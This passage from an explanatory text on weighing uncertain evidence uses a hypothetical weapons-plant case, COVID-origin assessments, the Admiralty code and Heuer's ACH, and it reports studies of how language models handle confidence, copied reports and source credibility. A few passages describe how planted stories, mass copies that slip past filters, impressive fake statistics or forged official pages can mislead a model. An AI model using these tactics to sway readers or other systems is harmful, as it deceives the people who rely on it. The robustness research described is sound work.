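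All four affected the answers. Officials were most willing to wait when the analysts expected that further work could change the assessment. Support for delay in that case averaged about 5.2 or 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further work was unlikely to change the assessment, support for delay was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they did not.

In a second survey, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated their own confidence in the three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns. For example, they thought they had plenty of reliable evidence about Hillary Clinton's chances of winning the 2016 election, but that reasonable people could disagree.

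These experiments show that people can understand the distinctions and that officials take them into account, but not that decisions improve as a result or that forecasts people felt confident about were more accurate.

### Whether a single probability is enough

Many decision theorists would say that the 11% already accounts for all the uncertainty that matters. Suppose moving away would do a resident near the plant 10 units of harm, and staying would do 100 if weapons work is going on. At 11%, staying has an expected harm of 11 units, so moving is slightly better. The choice is the same if the resident thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, because the average is still 11%. On this view, people who dislike the vaguer estimate are making a mistake.

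The argument works if the resident has to choose today. But suppose an inquiry next month will show whether the right figure is 2% or 20%. At 2% the resident would stay, with an expected loss of 2 units, and at 20% would move, with a loss of 10. The average loss is 6, so waiting saves 4 units compared with moving today, minus whatever harm the resident risks during the month. Waiting saves nothing if the inquiry can't change the 11% estimate.

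Confidence needs no new kind of mathematics, because the chances of 2% and 20% are just more probabilities. But someone who hears only "11%" doesn't have those probabilities and can't tell whether to wait.

Friedman and Zeckhauser add an ethical reason. Many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete evidence, however likely guilt seems, which is why courts restrict hearsay. This argument is more open to dispute, since inaction can also cause harm. Still, a user deciding whether to accuse the plant's managers publicly has good reason to ask what the estimate is based on.

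### The origin of COVID-19

US intelligence agencies have disagreed in public since 2021 about whether the virus first infected people through an animal or through an accident connected with research in Wuhan. ODNI's summaries of 2021 and 2023, press accounts of the Energy Department's view and a CIA statement of January 2025 give these positions:

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
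| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory accident (undecided until 2023) | Low |
| CIA | Research-related (undecided until January 2025) | Low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None given |

The CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but said both remained plausible. Press reports at the time attributed the change to a new review of existing evidence, not to new intelligence. "More likely" implies a probability above 50%, but it could be 51% or 80%. "Low confidence" means that the evidence behind that probability is weak, not that the probability is lower.

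News reports can mislead by leaving out the confidence level. When the Wall Street Journal revealed the Energy Department's change of mind in February 2023, it called a lab leak the most likely origin in its headline but gave the department's low confidence only in the article. The opposite mistake is to read "low confidence" as "improbable", which would reverse the CIA's judgment. The CIA made this mistake easier by putting its confidence and its likelihood in one sentence, as ODNI's 2021 summary had done. A press statement may not count as an analytic product under ICD 203, but combining the two confuses its readers in the same way.

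Comparing the table's labels across agencies can also mislead. The FBI's "moderate" confidence doesn't mean it considers a laboratory accident more probable than the Energy Department does. It may not even mean the FBI had better evidence, since agencies have used different criteria.

In a May 2020 assessment made public in June 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave equal weight to a laboratory origin and a natural one, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. Because it came so early in the pandemic, this even split was probably based on little evidence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, from a campaigning newsroom, explains that Livermore's argument was about what the Wuhan institute was capable of. Evidence of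 capability is weaker than evidence that an accident happened.

Official language has become more certain than the agencies' judgments. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak the "true origins" of the virus in its title. A statement in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes research at the Wuhan institute as "widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak. That phrase describes how common an opinion is, without giving a likelihood or a level of confidence. The Statesman reported that the agencies were still divided in June 2026.

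Outsiders can't judge the basis for any of these views very well, because much of it is still secret. A retired CIA officer has disputed ODNI's claim that it can't release more (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*). A model summarising the dispute should therefore give each agency's judgment and confidence separately, not average the labels or count agencies as votes.

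### How much evidence a model's belief is worth

An agency can at least look up the basis for its judgment. Li and colleagues tested whether language models retain any similar record, using nine downloadable models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Each model received evidence about a coin in one of two main forms. A record listed every toss in order, and a summary gave only the numbers of heads and tails. The order of the tosses carries no information about the coin's bias, so the two forms should count equally. The experimenters then added 16 new tosses, of which either 25% or 75% were heads, and measured how far the model's estimate moved. They fitted the estimates to this equation:

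estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

Here c is a constant, a measures how strongly the estimate still follows the old evidence, and S how strongly it follows the new. With m new tosses, the number of observations that the old belief is worth is:

weight = m × a / S

For the ideal observer in the earlier example, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones give an a of 64/82 and an S of 16/82. The ratio of a to S is 4, so the old tosses get a weight of 16 × 4 = 64, which matches their actual number. If a were 0.5 and S were 0.4, the same 64 tosses would get a weight of only 20.

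The experimenters asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability that the next toss is a head. An ideal observer would give matching answers. The table shows what 64 observations were worth in five of the nine models:

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
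| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 observations the weight of between 20 and 53 when they were presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Qwen3.5-397B gave a summary the weight of either 9 or 25 observations, depending only on the question.

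The differences persisted when a model's two starting estimates were nearly equal. For the six models they ran on their own computers, the experimenters paired records with summaries that had produced next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other. After the same 16 new tosses, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one in four models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far. In Qwen3-32B, the two estimates moved by similar amounts, but only when the model was asked about the next toss.

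Li and colleagues propose that these models don't store a count of the evidence behind a belief but recompute it each time from the text they are given. In one test they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the part of Llama-3.1-8B's processing that produced the answer. The belief's weight fell to 29% of its earlier value, and the influence of the old evidence on the current estimate fell to 34%. This fits the proposal but doesn't rule out a separate store. They also fixed seven predictions before testing three of the larger models, and eight of the 14 results they could evaluate met the prediction.

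Writing the counts down largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned in text before answering, they usually wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the totals. The same 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 observations in either form. But the answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Qwen3.8-27B made 183 miscounts that would change the answer, and it used its own number in 179 of those cases.

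Three commercial models did better overall. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, although Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so its result may also depend on written counts. GPT-6 Sol gave a record about the right weight but gave its summary only 55% to 73% as much.

Coins are much simpler than weapons programmes, and evidence about the guarded plant can't be counted in tosses. A closer comparison is a test in which a source stated the coin's probability without saying how many tosses it had seen. Reasoning did not lead the models to a common answer. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source once it had tosses of its own, Qwen3-32B usually calculated how likely the source was to be right, and Qwen3.5-122B often combined the source's figure with its own tosses according to the source's past accuracy. The result was worth only 3 to 9 observations.

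### When a user asks how firmly a model holds a view

Li and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a model can look up how much evidence it has, though a user who asks "how sure are you?" may assume it can. They leave open whether a model can predict how far it would revise its own beliefs, and their experiment covers only evidence supplied in the conversation, not beliefs from training. So a bare "I'm fairly confident" is weak evidence of how the model would respond to new facts.

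A better answer would start from the written evidence and say what would change the estimate. For the plant, the model could explain that 11% depends on an assumed starting probability and one inspection. It could also say how much the estimate would change if the inspectors had seen nearly all of the site or only a small part. The user can then see how firm the estimate is without the words "low confidence", and a developer can test the answer by giving the model each of those facts and checking whether the estimate changes as stated.

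A chatbot should take the same care when it condenses a long conversation into notes for later use. If the notes contain only "weapons work very unlikely, about 11%", it may later place more or less confidence in the figure than the original evidence justified. It should record the inspection, its date and the assumptions along with the number.

Writing the evidence down can also introduce errors, as the miscounted tosses show. If a model lists the defector, the exile group and the newspaper as three sources, it may become more confident in its estimate than it should be, because all three reports come from one person.

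## Judging the source apart from the report

How far the defector's story should move the 11% estimate for the guarded plant depends on who the defector is and how well the story fits the other evidence about the plant. Intelligence services grade the two separately, using a system that the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted.

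### The two scales of the Admiralty code

The letters and numbers of the Admiralty code have the following meanings, shortened from the descriptions in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*:

| Letter | The source | Number | The report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable, with no doubts and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable, with minor doubts | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
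| C | Fairly reliable, with some doubts | 3 | Possibly true: agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable, with significant doubts | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, but there is no other information |
| E | Unreliable, with a record of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A plausible but unconfirmed report from a usually reliable source gets B2. F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means that the report's accuracy can't be judged, so neither is the worst grade. A source who has never reported before gets an F, however honest they may be.

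NATO tells officers that the two ratings "must be considered independently of each other". One reason is that a source's record could otherwise count twice, once when an analyst marks a report down because a known liar brought it, and again when a reader discounts it because of the letter E. Separate grades also preserve combinations that deserve a closer look. An E1 is a liar's story that other people have independently confirmed. An A5 is a trusted agent's report that conflicts with everything else, which might mean that someone is deceiving the agent.

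The defector from the guarded plant has no track record, so the letter is F. The number is harder to choose. The fences around the site are consistent with the story, which suggests a 3, but the clean inspection counts against it, which suggests a 5. Someone who mistook the newspaper for an independent source might even choose 1.

The scale also rates new information oddly. The first person to reveal a well-kept secret has nobody to back them up, and that alone is enough for a rating of "doubtfully true". An older NATO standard put completely new information under 6, which seems fairer.

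Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, raised another problem, which is how an analyst should rate a report when several sources confirm each other about something highly improbable. A 1 describes how much support a report has and a 5 describes how badly it fits with other information, so both can apply to the same report.

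### Honesty and access

The letter and number ratings can't be independent if the number is the final probability that the report is true, because the source's record is part of the evidence for that probability. They can be independent if the number is the probability people would assign without this source, and the letter rates how much the source's word should change it. For the plant, the starting probability is then 11%, and the defector's reliability determines the likelihood ratio.

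Let g be the chance that the defector both knows what the plant makes and reports it truthfully. If either condition fails, assume that the story has nothing to do with the facts, and let s be the chance that the defector accuses the plant anyway. The likelihood ratio of an accusation is:

(g + (1 − g)s) / ((1 − g)s)

If g and s are both 0.5, the defector would accuse a weapons plant 75% of the time and an innocent plant 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so an accusation raises the odds of weapons work from 1:8 to 3:8, or a probability of about 27%.

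In this formula, g is zero and the ratio is 1 for both a liar and an honest person who never got inside the building. The probability stays at 11%, because a liar's story can still be true, by luck or because the truth happens to suit the liar. Discrediting a witness removes only the support that the witness provided, though people often treat it as disproving the claim.

The letter scale hides this distinction because it combines trustworthiness and competence in one grade. A source graded "C" might be a truthful driver who only heard rumours about the sealed wing, or a senior engineer with a grudge. An analyst would ask the driver how they knew, and the engineer for something that others could check.

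The value of s matters too. Suppose the exile group heard from several former employees and passed on only the account of the one who accused the plant. An accusation would then have reached the public in almost any case, so s is close to 1. With g still at 0.5, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 20%. Rewarding a source for telling the story the listener wants has a similar effect. Such a reward may have influenced Curveball, the Iraqi defector whose invented account helped make the case for the 2003 war.

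### How officers have used the code

In practice, officers have mostly given matching letters and numbers. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace examined 695 pairs of ratings from US Army field exercises. According to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, 87% of the pairs matched exactly (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and about 75% were B2. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

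The ratings for source and report should match to some extent, since sources with good records should bring more reports that turn out to be true. But if three out of four reports get a B2, a reader learns very little about any one of them from its grade.

In a follow-up study that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% on the number. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, made no difference.

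Samet then tested what the grades meant to 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished their intelligence training. They chose the more likely report in each of 100 pairs, gave probabilities for each grade and combination, and repeated most of this two weeks later. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. The number influenced their judgments of a report's truth much more than the letter did. Each captain's probabilities were fairly consistent, but the probabilities for the same grade varied widely between captains.

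The consistency may be overstated, because Samet had excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers. Even among those who remained, the captains' choices between two reports conflicted or tied with their own probabilities in about a third of cases.

These results are old and come from small groups, but two recent experiments give little reason to think the problem has gone away. Researchers asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and then 175 members of the public, to rate codes such as A1 and E5 with no report attached. Both groups gave higher ratings when either the letter or the number was better. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the letter.

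The analysts thought an E1 report was slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5, and the public's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. This is surprising because a report that deserves a 1 should be nearly certain to be accurate, whoever supplied it. The result suggests that many people average the two grades instead of considering what each one means. Professional training made little visible difference, though only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales.

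The newer experiments didn't confirm earlier signs that people become less consistent when the letter and number disagree. With a different scoring rule, answers were most stable for moderately mismatched codes, and the researchers called the evidence inconclusive. So there is better evidence that people merge the scales than that mismatched grades confuse them.

Samet proposed replacing both scales with a single probability that takes the source's record into account. Readers would no longer have to combine the grades, but mistakes would be harder to undo. If the defector's story raised the estimate from 11% to 27% and the defector later admits to inventing it, a reader who was given only the 27% won't know to return to 11%. A language model can easily record both figures.

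### One story counted several times

If a reader treats the newspaper's story as a second witness, as reliable as the first, the odds of weapons work rise from 3:8 to 9:8, and the probability from 27% to about 53%. Counting the exile group's statement as a third witness raises the probability to 77%, though nobody has learned anything new about the plant. This mistake, called circular reporting, happens when several outlets repeat one original report and people take the repeats for independent confirmation.

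The newspaper's story may be worth something extra if its reporters did their own work, such as finding the defector's name on an old payroll. Let r be the chance that each report is right, here 0.75, and let δ be the correlation between their errors. At δ = 0 they err independently, and at δ = 1 they are always right or wrong together. The likelihood ratio of two agreeing reports is:

(r² + δr(1 − r)) / ((1 − r)² + δr(1 − r))

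| Correlation of errors | Likelihood ratio | Probability of weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 34% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 27% |

A correlation of 0.5 between two reports removes nearly three quarters of what the second would add if it were fully independent. A newspaper that interviewed the same defector again and believed the same lies would add very little.

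Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies fell outside the sample. Most of the real copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed material.

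Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They invented people, wrote false statements about them, and presented each statement in one or more news reports. The table shows how often four models accepted the statements as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
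| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no way of knowing that the statements were false, and they accepted true statements about invented people at about the same rate. The important result is how the figures change across each row. Copies greatly increased acceptance in the two smaller models, and telling them that the copies came from one source didn't reduce it. Identical copies had fairly little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted the statement every time it was given three rewordings. A newspaper article about an exile group's statement is usually this kind of rewording.

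Gemini Pro's response to the note was also wrong. Three copies of one story provide as much evidence as one report, so with the note it should have accepted about 64% of the statements, as it did after a single report. Instead it rejected all of them, and the true ones as well. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that something was wrong.

Newer models can do much better when told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions, each with three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated how often the reports were right and how strongly errors within a source were correlated, so each of the 2,976 problems had an exact answer. The models answered once without guidance and once with an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source.

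When the reports from one source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability without guidance. They followed the instruction perfectly, which made their answers worse, typically by about 21 percentage points, because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate in this condition, but it became more accurate when the reports were exact copies. GPT-6 Luna usually failed to follow the instruction but still improved slightly.

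So counting each source once works for copies, but it wrongly merges reports that share only a label, such as those of two inspectors from the same agency who visit different buildings. The experiment is easier than the problem in practice, though, because a model reading the news isn't given the correlation between reports and has to infer who copied whom.

Even a model that recognises that several reports share an origin may give them too much weight. Medical reviewers count a clinical trial once, however many papers report it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) compares models' ability to tell that papers come from the same trial with the weight they give those papers, and finds that they give the trial too much weight.

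Developers can avoid the problem by removing copies before the model reads the reports. When Metales and colleagues showed only one report from each group of copies, phi4's acceptance rate for copied lies fell from 57–67% to 9%, while its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on copied lies, but its acceptance rate for true claims fell by ten points.

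This method depends on finding the copies. Software that compared wording missed every article rewritten by a language model. A test that compared names, numbers and quotations caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of the articles that real journalists had based on a common source, because journalists usually add their own details. The newspaper's story about the plant was also based on a common source with details added, so a model using such a test would probably still count it as separate.

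Someone planting a story can also succeed by spreading many copies of it. If a filter catches each copy with probability 0.92, the chance that at least one of ten copies gets past it is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A rule that accepts any claim with two apparently independent sources would then be wrong more often than not. Metales and colleagues have no remedy for outlets that agree on a lie in advance without copying each other. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators who use public material, calls verification the most critical and least explored stage. It found no proposal for a complete system that checks facts across sources, traces their origins and detects planted content.

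### What a denial is worth

The government denies that the plant makes weapons. A government with a secret weapons programme would deny it, and so would one that makes only vaccines. If the denial is almost certain in both cases, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 27%, so the denial should not be taken as a sign of guilt or innocence.

Silence can be stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose an innocent government would deny the story 98% of the time and a guilty one 90% of the time, since a few guilty governments prefer to say nothing. A denial then lowers the probability only from 27% to 26%, but silence is five times as likely from a guilty government (10% against 2%) and raises the probability to 65%. This result depends heavily on the invented 2%. Some governments never comment on guarded sites, and others are happy for their neighbours to worry. If an innocent government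 would stay silent 10% of the time for such reasons, silence would not change the probability.

A denial is more informative when a false one would be risky to make. If the government invites inspectors to open any building they like tomorrow, it takes a risk that a guilty government would usually avoid. If 40% of innocent governments and 10% of guilty ones would make such an offer, the ratio is 0.25 and the probability falls to about 9%, even before the inspectors arrive. Checkable details have a similar effect. A government that names the hospitals that bought its vaccines gives reporters an easy way to expose a lie.

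The exact wording of a denial also matters. "We have never made weapons at this plant" answers the accusation directly, while "we honour all our treaty commitments" may be true only under the government's own reading of the treaty. If officials normally flatly deny false stories, a vague answer is a little like silence. An admission would be far stronger evidence than any denial, because an innocent government has little reason to confess.

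After the inspection, the defector's story and an ordinary denial, the case looks like this:

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inspection | Inspectors | 0.5 | 11% |
| Accusation | Defector | 3 | 27% |
| Exile group's report | The same defector | 1 | 27% |
| Newspaper story | The exile group | 1 | 27% |
| Denial | The accused government | 1 | 27% |

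Three of the five items change nothing. A summary that gave each of them a sentence would be accurate, but a reader might think the case has much more support than it does.

Models that search the web often make the opposite mistake by leaving out disagreement among their sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) split models' answers into separate claims and checked each against every page the model had read. On 100 questions where the pages disagreed, more than half of the claims had support from some pages and opposition from others. Asking for balance hardly helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's share of such claims fell from 51% to 50%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 54% to 56% under the most strongly worded prompt.

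Liu and colleagues' score rewards an answer for acknowledging both sides, which is useful on contested questions. But it counts pages rather than independent sources, and it doesn't measure how much weight each source deserves. An answer like "Exiles accuse the plant and the government denies it" would probably score well, though it gives the user no idea how likely it is that the plant is doing weapons work.

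### How models choose between sources

Language models prefer some kinds of sources to others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

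Repetition could overturn this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice against one table from a government agency, all 13 models favoured the user. The repetition moved their answers by about 30 percentage points on average. Identical tables from two different users moved them by about 34 points, but when the experimenters listed both users above a single table, the effect shrank to about 6 points. The models were apparently responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

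Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. They acknowledge that the method may not work outside their simple setting.

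A model that trusts governments over strangers may still be unable to tell a good newspaper from a bad one. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 132 real news outlets that earlier researchers had rated for reliability. A model answered a question with a number, was told that an outlet gave a different number, and answered again. If models weighed sources sensibly, their answers would move further towards a reliable outlet's number than an unreliable one's.

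When two outlets made the same claim, the 13 models moved further towards it for the more reliable outlet only 51% or 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They responded about twice as strongly to an outlet's popularity, though this effect was also weak. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

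The claims themselves may be part of the explanation, since most gave half, a third, double or triple the true figure. When a respected newspaper appears to give a wildly wrong number, ignoring its reputation is reasonable. But the models also failed to use information they had about the outlets. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each outlet before answering, their ratings correlated moderately with the experts' (0.41), and they made better use of the source. A developer can easily add that instruction, although the newest model tested was GPT-5 and current models may need it less.

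A national reliability rating wouldn't settle the defector's case anyway, because someone can be reliable about one subject and not another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) studied how far models extend trust from a good record on one subject to claims about others. In an invented village, one man had correctly forecast the river level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Each then gave explanations that nobody could check for local events, such as a summer fever. Some explanations blamed natural causes, such as goat pens on the east bank, and others blamed spirits.

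Five of the six models gave natural explanations between 18 and 30 points more credence, on a 100-point scale, when they came from the better forecaster. The difference was at most 6 points for explanations involving spirits. If the better forecaster said a river spirit had supplied his forecasts, the models also trusted him less about the goats.

It makes sense to count a source's track record only on the subjects it bears on. But the models may have given the natural explanations too much credit, since someone who can read a river doesn't necessarily know what causes fevers. A defector who correctly described the plant's canteen has shown that they worked there, but not that they know what happens in the sealed wing. The Admiralty code rates a source's reliability with a single letter, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge.

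Guan also found that a speaker's fit with the topic affects models' judgments. In an earlier survey, people found meaningless New Age statements more credible when a scientist said them than when a spiritual leader did. The models' judgments mostly favored the spiritual leader, but they favored the scientist when Guan replaced the New Age vocabulary with physics terms, although the statements were still meaningless. An invented story about weapons might similarly gain credibility if it seems to come from an engineer and uses an engineer's vocabulary.

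*Trust, but Don't Verify* shows that impressive numbers can have this effect even when they are impossible. In one simulated conversation, an analyst estimates that 75% of customers will stay, based on a sample of 2,400, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. The real margin would be about 1.7 points. When the six models reviewed this claim alone, they almost always spotted the mistake. They were much worse at spotting an impossible figure in a marketing example, where detecting the error required more specialised knowledge.

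When the same claim appeared among four conflicting sources, the models mostly gave the analyst credit for it. Across all examples, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that an interval was suspiciously narrow, then decided to give the analyst's work significant weight anyway.

Pradhan and Goley, who ran the experiment, also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that this produced general scepticism instead of better judgment. That seems slightly too harsh, because some models did discriminate somewhat between bad and good statistics. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.39 on their scale and that of valid ones by 0.18, and Sonnet and GPT-5.4 showed the same tendency. But all three also gave less weight to sound evidence, and the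 checklist made Qwen 32B trust both valid and impossible statistics more.

An exile group that wanted to persuade a chatbot could therefore add a precise production figure to the defector's story. The models found errors more easily when they checked each report alone, so a developer could have the model do that before combining the reports. This experiment did not test whether doing so would also improve the final answer.

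### When the official source is the accused party

Preferring official sources is sensible for the questions Schuster and colleagues asked. A civil registry records when people were born and rarely has a reason to falsify it. The guarded plant is different because the government has both the best access and the strongest motive to deceive. Its accuracy on birth dates and population figures is little evidence of its honesty when the truth would expose a secret weapons programme.

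A model that carried over its usual preference could make a large error. Suppose it assumed that the government is right 75% of the time on this question, as on others. The denial would then have a likelihood ratio of one third, which would cancel the defector's story and bring the estimate back from 27% to 11%. But the government would have issued the same denial whether or not it was making weapons, so the denial should not change the estimate.

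Schuster and colleagues do not recommend a fixed order of trust. They point out that interest groups can capture institutions and that people on the margins are sometimes more credible than officials. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans thought the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The individual was the better source because he knew the subject and the newspaper served a government with a stake in it.

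None of this justifies believing the exiles by default. They have a motive too, and the government may be telling the truth. Official records can be evidence against the officials who keep them. If the health ministry's purchasing accounts from before the accusation list no vaccines from the plant, those accounts are stronger evidence than the ministry's press release, because the clerks who compiled them weren't trying to answer the defector. Statements that harm the speaker's interests deserve extra weight for a similar reason.

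A model also has to check that a source claiming to be official is authentic. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing in the conversation authenticates it. Because the models give government sources more weight, they could also give more weight to a forged page with a ministry's name at the top. The same caution applies to a user who claims to have worked at the plant.

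A general preference for official sources doesn't help when one government accuses another, as when the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test and China denied it. Both sources are official, and both governments have interests at stake. Each statement is informative only to the extent that the government making it would have been less likely to do so if it were false.

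## Comparing alternative explanations

After the inspection and the defector's accusation, the probability of weapons work at the guarded plant is about 27%. The remaining 73% belongs to other explanations, which account for the accusation in different ways. If the plant makes only vaccines, the defector is probably lying or repeating a rumour. If it studies protection against germ weapons, the defector may have honestly misunderstood the work there.

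Richards Heuer, who developed ACH for the CIA, thought analysts usually considered such alternatives too late. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of analysis, he writes that most of them pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. The same evidence would often have supported a different answer equally well.

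### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer's alternative is to compare all the explanations at once, on paper, because few people can keep track of so many combinations in their heads. An analyst using ACH works as follows:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who think differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions and any evidence that ought to exist but is missing.
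3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
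6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important items were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
8. State in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important, and the one people were most likely to skip. Its purpose is to find diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under one explanation than under another. In his example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can learn little from it about which illness the patient has.

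Heuer also warns against dropping an explanation just because no evidence supports it. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was secretly preparing a test, and would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see the preparations. This is good advice, and it amounts to asking for the detection probability. He also claims that this would almost certainly have made the analysts more alert to deception, but that is easier to claim in hindsight.

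### A matrix for the guarded plant

Suppose there are three possible explanations for the plant. It may be doing weapons work, whether or not it also makes vaccines. It may make only vaccines. Or it may do defensive research that the treaty banning biological weapons allows, such as testing treatments against germs an enemy might use. A real list would be longer. For instance, the government might want its neighbours to suspect weapons it doesn't have.

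| Evidence | Weapons | Vaccines only | Defensive research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences around the site | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Clean inspection | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Defector's accusation | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Government's denial | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The accusation has only one row because the exile group and the newspaper both got it from the defector. It is consistent with defensive research because a worker who saw dangerous germs behind locked doors could easily have mistaken the place for a weapons laboratory.

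The fences don't help to tell the explanations apart, because any government would fence off a site with dangerous germs or expensive equipment. An analyst should therefore drop the fences from the evidence at step 4, together with the denial. If the photographs also showed watchtowers and anti-aircraft guns, they would help, because few vaccine factories have those.

Marking the clean inspection "inconsistent" with weapons work is too strong. With a detection probability of 0.5, a weapons plant would get a clean report half the time. If the inspectors had seen only the canteen, the right mark would be "irrelevant", and if they had searched every room for a month, a clean report would nearly refute weapons work. The matrix doesn't show how thorough the inspection was unless the analyst adds that information.

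By Heuer's rule, defensive research is the most likely explanation because it has no evidence against it.

### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Heuer mentions a refinement in which the analyst puts a probability in each cell instead of a mark. The question is how likely the analyst would be to see this evidence if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule can combine these numbers with the prior probabilities. For each explanation, the analyst multiplies the prior by the probability of each item of evidence, and then divides by the total for all the explanations:

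P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E | H₂) + …]

Here P(H₁ | E) is the probability of the first explanation given the evidence, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true.

The prior probability of weapons work was 20%. Suppose the other 80% is split into 70% for vaccines only and 10% for defensive research. Suppose also that a defector would accuse a vaccine plant 20% of the time and a defensive laboratory 60% of the time. The average of these two accusation rates, weighted by the priors, is 25%, which is the chance of a false accusation used earlier.

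| | Weapons | Vaccines only | Defensive research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 20% | 70% | 10% |
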